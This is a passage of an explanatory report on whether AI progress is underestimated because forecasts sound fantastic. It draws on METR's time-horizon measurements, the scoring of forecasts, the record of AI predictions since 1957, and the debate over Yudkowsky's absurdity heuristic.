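# Do people underestimate AI progress because forecasts of it sound like science fiction?

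## The claim and how it can be tested

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) only a few years ahead often describe machines that sound like science fiction compared with those that exist at the time. Some writers argue that this contrast leads people to dismiss forecasts that later come true, and so to underestimate how fast AI improves. In this report, an underestimate is a dated, checkable forecast that fell short of the outcome or gave it a low probability.

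METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, ranks software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, METR (2026) put that length at about 3.5 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, it was "at least 16 hours". METR added that model to its chart in May 2026 and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours. If the figure is exactly 16 hours, the length grew about 270-fold in a little over three years.

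In early 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old, nobody could have forecast the second figure in METR's terms, because METR did not publish the measure until March 2025. In plain words, the forecast would have been that by the spring of 2026 a program would take on software jobs that take an expert two full working days and finish about half of them unaided. Most listeners would probably have found this far-fetched, but that is a guess about past reactions by someone who knows the outcome. Such guesses are poor evidence because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was.

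### Three claims that often run together

The argument from strangeness contains three claims:

1. Forecasts of AI a few years ahead feel fantastic to the people who hear them.
2. Forecasts of AI fall short of the outcome more often than they overshoot it.
3. The feeling causes the shortfall.

The feeling is the easiest of these to document. In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reporter who spent an afternoon at METR's office wrote that if the measurements were even close to correct, things were "about to get very weird". Ratings from a sample of people of how strange a forecast sounds, collected before anyone knows the result, would be better evidence. Strangeness also need not produce disbelief. The reporter came away uneasy but did not dismiss the measurements. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set out to calm what he described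 as panic on Twitter after METR published the Mythos reading, a reaction which implies that the people panicking had not rejected it.

To test whether forecasts of AI progress fall short, a researcher can compare old, dated forecasts with the outcomes and count how many fell short. This test doesn't require any evidence about psychology.

The causal claim is much harder to test. Since 2007, writers have called the suspected mechanism the absurdity heuristic, meaning that people judge a claim improbable because it does not resemble what they are used to. To test for it, a researcher would have to vary how strange a forecast sounds and keep everything else the same. One could give two random groups the same forecast, worded plainly for one and fantastically for the other, and compare the probabilities they assign. Or one could have raters who do not know the outcomes score a few hundred old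 forecasting questions for strangeness, then check whether, among quantities that grew equally fast, forecasters underestimated the strangest ones most.

Without some such comparison, a shortfall tells us little about its cause, and a small calculation makes the point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, found that the task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose someone in March 2023 had somehow known that rate and continued it for the 38 months to May 2026:

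$$3.5 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{38/7} \approx 151 \text{ minutes}$$

That is two and a half hours, and the Mythos reading is at least six times as long. The calculation involved no sense of absurdity, and it fell short because the pace changed. In METR's January 2026 re-estimate, the length has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other causes can also make a forecast fall short without any sense of absurdity, such as exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage.

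### What the time horizon measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks are hard to use for long-range forecasting because models soon get near-perfect scores on them. Researchers then write a harder test, but they can't compare its scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this prevents them from drawing a long trend line.

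METR's way round this was to use human working time as the common ruler. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

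Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length $t$ at which the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series in round numbers. The last row is METR's measurement for Mythos Preview.

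| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT) | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 (added to chart) | at least 16 hours |

The lower rows are much less reliable than the upper ones. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January were eight hours or longer. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. Lee concluded in April that the latest Claude was clearly better than its predecessors,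 but that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. GPT-4's time horizon was within this flat range, so roughly the first three of the eight doublings between it and Mythos Preview were relatively easy.

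People also misread the number. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on self-contained, computer-marked tasks that would take a capable newcomer with little context two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or do whatever a person does in that time. Nor does the model have an even chance on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was erratic on the rest. Marcus objects that 50% is a low success rate for anyone who cares about reliability. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased.

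METR has since extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. According to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

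### Resolving and scoring a forecast

Resolving a forecasting question means settling it by its stated rules once the outcome is known. The answer can depend on the details of those rules, as with the question "Will GPT-5's 50% time horizon exceed three hours?" In August 2025 METR's figure was 2 hours 17 minutes, as a user of the forum LessWrong recorded at the time (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In January 2026 METR re-estimated the same model on its larger suite at 3 hours 34 minutes. This changes the answer from no to yes, so a usable question has to name the source, the date of the reading and what happens after a revision. "Will any model exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026?" also needs a rule on whether an estimate of "at least 16 hours", with a warning attached, counts.

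In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) judged that most earlier attempts to forecast AI had not been very effective, and suspected that this was partly because of the targets chosen. The most common target was machine intelligence in general, which was vague and had no metric.

When the answer is a quantity or a date, forecasters often give a median, the value they think the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below. A group's median forecast is usually the middle one of its members' answers. When the answer is yes or no, forecasters give a probability, and one standard way to grade it is the log score, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and they range from zero for full confidence in the right answer to infinity for full confidence in the wrong one.

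Suppose a sceptic gives a startling advance a 10% chance, an enthusiast gives it 60%, and it happens. On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, the sceptic gets $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ and the enthusiast gets $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. Now suppose both gave the same probabilities for ten such advances, and only this one happened. On each of the other nine, the sceptic scores $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$ and the enthusiast scores $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$, so the totals are 3.25 for the sceptic and 8.76 for the enthusiast. Events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen about one time in ten, so one surprise isn't enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one. If six of the ten advances had happened, the sceptic would have scored 14.24 and the enthusiast 6.73, which would be evidence that the sceptic had underestimated progress.

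### Remembered successes

Much of the popular case for taking strange forecasts seriously rests on single surprises. In October 1903, a New York Times editorial put the flying machine one to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew that December. The story is true, but people remember it because the editorial was wrong, and they forget the writers who scoffed at inventions that never worked. If a thousand forecasts sound fantastic and fifty come true, someone who gave each a 5% chance was perfectly calibrated, but an opponent can still embarrass that person with fifty quotations.

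The same selection can make trend extrapolation (forecasting by continuing a measured rate of change) look far more dependable than the evidence supports. In their 1995 textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present this success as an exception to a poor record, and citing it alone would leave that record out.

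A fair test therefore uses forecasts written down before the outcome, and includes every forecast in a set chosen without looking at the results, including the failures on both sides. The same LessWrong thread has a good example. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress from the spring of 2025, included a curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and a commenter could not see how a model with eight times that horizon would appear before January. According to the figures in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's 80% series reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The commenter was right about the date, and the curve was wrong by a few months. If the episode were retold without its dates, either one could be made to look correct.

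### Which way the errors lean

Large errors show bias only if they tend to fall in one direction. Forecasters who miss high as often as low are inaccurate and should express more uncertainty, but if they keep missing low, they could improve by raising every forecast. The log score doesn't record whether a forecast was too high or too low, so the misses in each direction have to be counted separately.

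If median forecasts have no systematic bias, each has an even chance of underestimating progress. The probability that at least nine of ten independent forecasts do so by luck is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. This calculation doesn't hold if the forecasts aren't independent. Ten questions about 2026 all depend on that year's chips, funding and research advances, so one fast year can turn all ten forecasts into underestimates. Together they are then worth little more than a single observation. The same problem arises when ten forecasters read one another's work. Only a pattern of underestimates that persists across questions, people and years is good evidence of a systematic bias.

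Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, seems to have leaned too fast in his expectations for 2025 and too slow for 2026, so quoting either episode alone would misdescribe him. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), written that August, he recalled finding the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, a possibility he took seriously but not his median forecast. GPT-5 had reached a little over two hours. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that for 2026 Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR then estimated a factor of about 2 at Anthropic, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, though this was for the pace of capability gains, which is a different quantity.

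Whether people underestimate or overestimate AI progress can also depend on which quantity is measured. Naam compares benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about research work inside their own companies. He finds that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (a figure he adjusted upward) and about 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a success rate of 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

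Naam concludes that the influential forecasts overestimate AI, which holds if they were forecasts of ordinary work inside a laboratory. As he acknowledges, *AI 2027* projected task lengths as METR defines them and warned that real work could lag well behind. A forecast of METR's time horizon should be judged against METR's measurements, and a forecast of what agents finish inside OpenAI against OpenAI's records. A tally of only one kind of forecast could show a tendency to overestimate or underestimate AI when the other kind would show the opposite.

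## 1957 to 1999: Forecasts that promised too much

The founders of artificial intelligence made forecasts that sounded far-fetched, believed them, and were mostly wrong about the dates. In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, his partner on a program that searched for proofs of mathematical theorems. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the talk's four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon told the audience that he did not aim to surprise or shock them, so he presumably knew the forecasts would sound far-fetched.

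Two later forecasts by Simon and by Marvin Minsky, another founder, were broader. The wording below comes from Muehlhauser (2016), who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he tracked down the original texts of many early predictions.

| Forecast | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 1997, thirty years late |
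| Simon and Newell, 1957 | a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | no agreed date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | a computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | no agreed date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements about programs | 1967 | no agreed date |
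| Simon, 1960 | within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | not met |
| Minsky, 1967 | within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | about 1997 | not met |

Only the chess forecast has a clear date of success, 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. The other three from 1957 depend on words such as "important", "considerable" and "most", which no one had defined.

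Simon based his forecasts on a handful of working programs. One learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one played fair checkers, one composed music and one designed small electric motors. He conceded that such programs were "still very few". In 1958, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to write of machines that think, learn and create without defining the terms. His complaint did not address Simon's dates. Simon never recanted. In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. But he had also forecast a deadline, and the wait for a chess champion was four times as long as he had said.

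Writers often date Simon's twenty-year forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and thinks people exaggerate it. He doubts that Simon meant high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and some face-to-face services. That makes his economic forecast more modest, but he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

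A famous quotation attributed to Minsky probably shouldn't be counted among the period's forecasts. In 1970 a journalist for Life magazine quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has plain errors elsewhere, including a reference to "Ronald" Turing.

The mathematician I. J. Good publicly revised his forecasts for AI. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so it would arrive between roughly 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would be designing better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994 (give or take ten years), 16 years later than the date he gave in 1962.

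### Why the founders expected so much

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. The organisers had built computers or worked out the theory behind them, and they had broken the problem into sensible parts. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people had managed before. Nobody had strong reason to think that understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, would be far harder.

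This complicates the claim that the absurdity heuristic makes people underrate whatever is unfamiliar. The Dartmouth group also judged by familiarity, but they overestimated progress because language and vision felt easy to them. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, some of the founders also believed that the principles behind great chess would explain all intelligence. Chess programs eventually beat the world champion, but their success didn't confirm that belief.

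### The doubters and their reasons

Sceptics in the 1960s gave mostly technical reasons for rejecting AI forecasts, which suggests they weren't reacting to how wild the forecasts sounded. But we only have the reasons they gave in public.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, observed in 1961 that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult for computers. He suspected that they would need a different kind of computer, in which no single component has a simple job that anyone can describe. Two years later he wrote that technology tends to grow exponentially but forecasters extend straight lines, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". He added that they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes "as being too fanciful". So by 1963 Shannon had made most of the argument that people underestimate progress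 because forecasts of it sound strange. Yet in the same article he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Even allowing for the bias he had described, he doubted the optimists, and he was right about the next few decades.

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, admitted he was no expert on computers. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, told him his picture of the field was static. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if programmed properly. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He was asking for a deadline because nobody can score a forecast without one.

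The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial criticism, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He said that AI research repeatedly went from early success and grand claims to unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way. He also argued that human language is ambiguous without its context, that people recognise objects through unconscious processes, and that programs of the time had nothing equivalent. Armstrong and colleagues call these points astoundingly prescient. Muehlhauser expected a poor argument but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

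Dreyfus's forecast for the next decade was good, but he underestimated what computers would do in the long run because he judged their limits by the methods of his day. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to turn to machines that were not digital. Digital computers went on to beat the best human chess players and to win the quiz show Jeopardy, whose clues are often ambiguous. Dreyfus had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods for the problems he identified.

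Dreyfus's record also shows how hard it was to know whom to trust. He was an abrasive outsider who contradicted the leading experts, and Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 could reasonably have found him implausible. The researchers he criticised barely replied to him.

### How typical the optimism was

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but he warns that most early AI papers contained no forecast of when human-level machines would arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. In that case, the surviving quotations come mostly from the optimists.

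In the earliest survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% answered 20 to 50 years and 42% answered more than 50. Most were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky. But the 50 years ended in 2022, when the model behind the original ChatGPT had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. On any ordinary reading of "adult human level", well over half of the respondents expected it too soon.

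After about 1973, few experts said that human-level AI might arrive in the medium term. American military funding for AI fell, and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support at all but two universities. Muehlhauser found that the histories generally agree that most researchers had realised how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s. He thinks they stayed quiet partly because they had learned from their own failed promises. He knows of no further survey of experts on the question until 2005.

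Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, this time for expert systems, programs that applied a human specialist's rules to one narrow task. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes, with some hesitation, that this boom was about commercial tools and had little to do with HLMI. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, researchers who remembered the 1960s coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow inflated expectations.

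The years after 1973 matter more to the argument from strangeness than the failed forecasts themselves. A researcher in 1985 who gave human-level AI a low probability within 20 years could have doubted it because colleagues had promised it for 1978 or 1980, without finding the idea absurd. Anyone who saw only his estimate couldn't have distinguished his doubt from absurdity bias. A listener in 1957 who discounted Simon's forecasts purely because they sounded wild would still have been closer to the truth than Simon was. If people used the absurdity heuristic then, it would have made them more accurate.

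### Ninety-five dated predictions

Quotations from famous people are a poor sample, so several researchers have tried to collect predictions systematically. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. Of these, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of writing. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed clustered in much the same way.

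One popular explanation is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. Only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the explanation fails. Another explanation is that about 20 years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career. The clustering fits this explanation but doesn't establish anyone's motives.

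The paper became better known for reporting that the predictions of experts and non-experts looked the same, but that result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, and the same people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

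Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, but the order is plausible, since people who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it.

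The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version containing 65 predictions and found that 46 came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three dated from 1971 to 1992. People connected with the futurists had assembled the collection, and he thinks machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

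Until human-level AI exists, events can show that a dated forecast of it was too early, but not that it was too late. If someone predicts it for 2150, for example, we can't know that the date is too late until human-level AI arrives. All 15 expired predictions in the collection therefore had to be overestimates of progress, and so would any others that more searching turned up. They show that particular people expected too much, but they can't show that AI forecasters as a group tend to. To test that, we need targets that have been reached, such as the chess title, or lists of forecasts that all fall due at the same time.

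### Lists that fell due

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published such a list in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. It named 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel grade them. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each item on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" An item counted as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades.

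About 45% of the items passed. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communications, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Months-long human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives came near the bottom.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, and the log score shows what such confidence costs. If they gave each item 90%, their average score was

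$$-(0.45 \ln 0.9 + 0.55 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.31$$

Someone who gave every item 50% would have scored 0.69, so Kahn and Wiener would have done better by tossing a coin.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. Forecasts made with 90% confidence that are right 80% of the time get a log score of 0.54, which is better than a coin flip's. A reader who distrusted all futurists because of their failed forecasts about hibernation and nuclear excavation would therefore have been too sceptical about computers. But forecasts of machine intelligence from the same years did badly, even though faster computers were supposed to make it possible.

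John Kay, an economist who reread a version of the list three decades later, found one clear underestimate even in electronics. The forecasters expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer and did not foresee cheap personal computers. They also mentioned two-way pocket phones only with a "perhaps". Kay is amused that they considered the mobile phone far-out, and their doubt is a small example in favour of the argument from strangeness. But the same list included personal flying platforms and programmed dreams, which were stranger and never arrived.

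Science fiction writers offer a different test, because they did not avoid strange ideas. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) describes a grading he commissioned of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI and were not famous merely for having been right. In about eight weeks, Arb Research searched their non-fiction and had contractors score hundreds of predictions. Karnofsky concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

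The programmer Dan Luu is much harsher about futurists. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid choosing them himself, and all of them had poor records. Many had written too vaguely to score. Among those he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time and Patrick Dixon 10%. The forecasters who did better in his essay, such as the engineer Steve Yegge at 50%, knew their subject in depth, but Luu picked them from memory, so they are not a fair sample.

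Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many forecasts for 2009, which have received very different grades. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order, counting anything that was true by 2011. Of the 531 judgements, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", for a total of 42%. Another 46% were false or weakly false, and the volunteers couldn't classify the rest. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. One admirer cited a Wikipedia list for the second score, but Luu checked that list and found 7% of it correct.

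Luu graded a different list of forecasts from the volunteers, so the gap between 7% and 42% isn't only due to how strictly they graded. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for forecasts as specific as Kurzweil's. But neither these gradings nor Albright's include a baseline of what other informed people expected at the time, so we can't tell whether a forecaster saw something that others missed. Still, most of the misses were forecasts of advances that hadn't happened by the predicted date, as with Simon and Minsky.

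### Did the early forecasts lack a measured trend?

Someone who believes today's forecasts of rapid progress can reply that Simon and Minsky are the wrong comparison, because they extrapolated from a few demonstrations and forecasters now have years of measurements.

This describes the 1950s and 1960s accurately. Simon cited the speed of research in the field but gave no series of numbers, and Good called his dates guesses. Chess allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Simon forecast a computer champion by judgement and was off by 30 years. In the example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig got the year right by extending past ratings. However, their textbook appeared only two years before the event, while Simon was forecasting ten years ahead, so part of the difference in accuracy must come from the shorter period.

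Several of the failed forecasts were also based on measured trends. Of the three predictions from 1971 to 1992 in Muehlhauser's collection, two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's. The growth was real, but the forecasters relied on judgement to get from enough computing power to a working mind. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress from more work and money, from "insight", which needs ideas nobody has had yet. A trend in computing power can predict grind fairly well but not when a missing idea will arrive, and forecasters who used such trends seldom argued that no idea was missing.

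Kurzweil based his forecasts on trends, and they failed most clearly where he measured the trends badly. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. Kahn and Wiener also drew on historical rates of innovation. According to Kay, anyone who projected those rates forward from 1966 in materials, transport or medicines would have expected far more than happened.

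The reply therefore works when a forecast extends a long, well-measured series of the quantity it predicts, as with chess ratings. It is much weaker when a forecaster measures one thing and predicts another. METR's time horizon data, which go back to 2019, can support a forecast of next year's time horizon, as chess ratings supported Russell and Norvig's forecast. A forecast that AI will replace most office workers by some date needs a further step from task length to jobs, and that step depends on judgement as much as Moravec's step from computing power to minds did.

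## Since 2007: The dispute over whether absurdity is evidence

Claude Shannon complained in 1963 that forecasters overlook inventions that seem too fanciful. In September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning, named the suspected error and proposed a theory to explain it. *Absurdity Heuristic*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists three essays he published on the subject within a week.

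In one of them he asked readers to imagine living in 1901 and having to choose between two sets of outlandish statements, one false and one true. The true set included the claims that the universe has an exact speed limit and that lengths change for anything moving close to it. He thought the true statements would have sounded no less absurd than the false ones. Readers replied that physicists had proposed the change in lengths by 1892, so specialists in 1901 might not have found it absurd. Yudkowsky agreed that specialists often anticipate such discoveries. He concluded that judging what is possible requires deep technical knowledge, and that how absurd something sounds should count for nothing.

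### Yudkowsky's argument

The theory starts from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Someone who relies on it may guess that a quiet, tidy stranger is a librarian, though salespeople are far more common. Yudkowsky described the absurdity heuristic as the converse, in which people think an outcome is less probable the less it resembles what they expect from a situation. His examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking.

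Yudkowsky also suspected that people object more fiercely when a strange claim would ruin a plan or suggests a swindle. If a man says he saw a little blue man in the street, you think he is odd, but if he asks for your wallet and promises that a little blue man will bring you gold in return, you get angry. Yudkowsky wondered whether something similar explains why people object so vehemently to technology forecasts, but he had no experiment to support the idea.

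A heuristic isn't necessarily a bias. Yudkowsky credited this point to the economist Robin Hanson, whose post *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* he was partly following up. Most objects do fall when dropped, and most claims that sound like nonsense are nonsense. The problem is to say in advance when the heuristic will fail. Scott Alexander's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a later essay on the same subject, reprints the three situations that Yudkowsky proposed:

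1. Known laws give a different answer. Anyone who can calculate the lift on a helium balloon should expect it to rise, however odd a rising object seems.
2. Other abstract evidence, such as a set of studies, gives a different answer, and people reject it because the conclusion seems absurd.
3. The surface features of the world change so much over the period in question that resemblance to the present is no guide. Yudkowsky thought this was usually true over fifty years.

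He called the error absurdity bias in all three situations. The term covers cases where a judgement of absurdity overrides better evidence and cases where people rely on such a judgement though it doesn't work.

For known laws, he gave the example of the radio pioneer Lee de Forest. In 1913 de Forest's accusers charged him with fraud for selling shares in a radio telephone company, and cited his "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris two years later, so the accusers were wrong about radio. But de Forest was asking the public for money, and people have good reasons to distrust a man selling shares even when his product doesn't sound strange.

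The example for abstract evidence is weaker. Yudkowsky wrote that studies show that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, and that people who can't accept this because "medicine cures" are biased. But a reader who doubts the studies may reject the conclusion without bias. An early commenter suggested that distrust of abstract reasoning may be part of the cause. In the commenter's view, a sense of absurdity seems direct and reliable, while abstract reasoning seems prone to mistakes and overconfidence, and people who are bad at it tend to play it down.

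Yudkowsky did advise ruling things out, but by known laws rather than surface impressions. He wrote that no event of the 20th century that would have seemed absurd in the 19th broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the law in its 1850 form, and that physicists kept it by counting mass as energy. The correction is fair, but it hardly weakens Yudkowsky's advice.

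Forecasts of AI a few years ahead fit this scheme poorly. There is no equivalent of conservation of energy for working out what a program won't be able to do by 2029. METR's time horizon series wasn't available in early 2023, so a sceptic who had only ChatGPT to go on was relying on a rough impression because there was little else to use. Someone who has now seen the series and rejects its continuation merely because it sounds silly is making the error that Yudkowsky described. His point about the instability of the surface concerned fifty-year intervals. In most fields, resemblance to the present is an excellent guide to the next three years, so his argument applies to short forecasts only if AI changes much faster than other things do.

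### Did "Absurd!" do worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky made the much bolder claim that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done worse than maximum entropy. Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, so each answer to a yes-or-no question gets 50%. He thought people would have done better to say "I don't know".

The log score makes this claim testable. Suppose that "absurd" means a probability of 1%, and that a fraction $f$ of the claims people dismiss in this way come true. Their average score, where lower is better, is

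$$-f\ln 0.01-(1-f)\ln 0.99 \approx 4.605f+0.010(1-f)$$

Someone who gives every claim 50% always scores $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. The two scores are equal when

$$f=\frac{\ln 0.99-\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99-\ln 0.01}\approx\frac{0.683}{4.595}\approx 0.149$$

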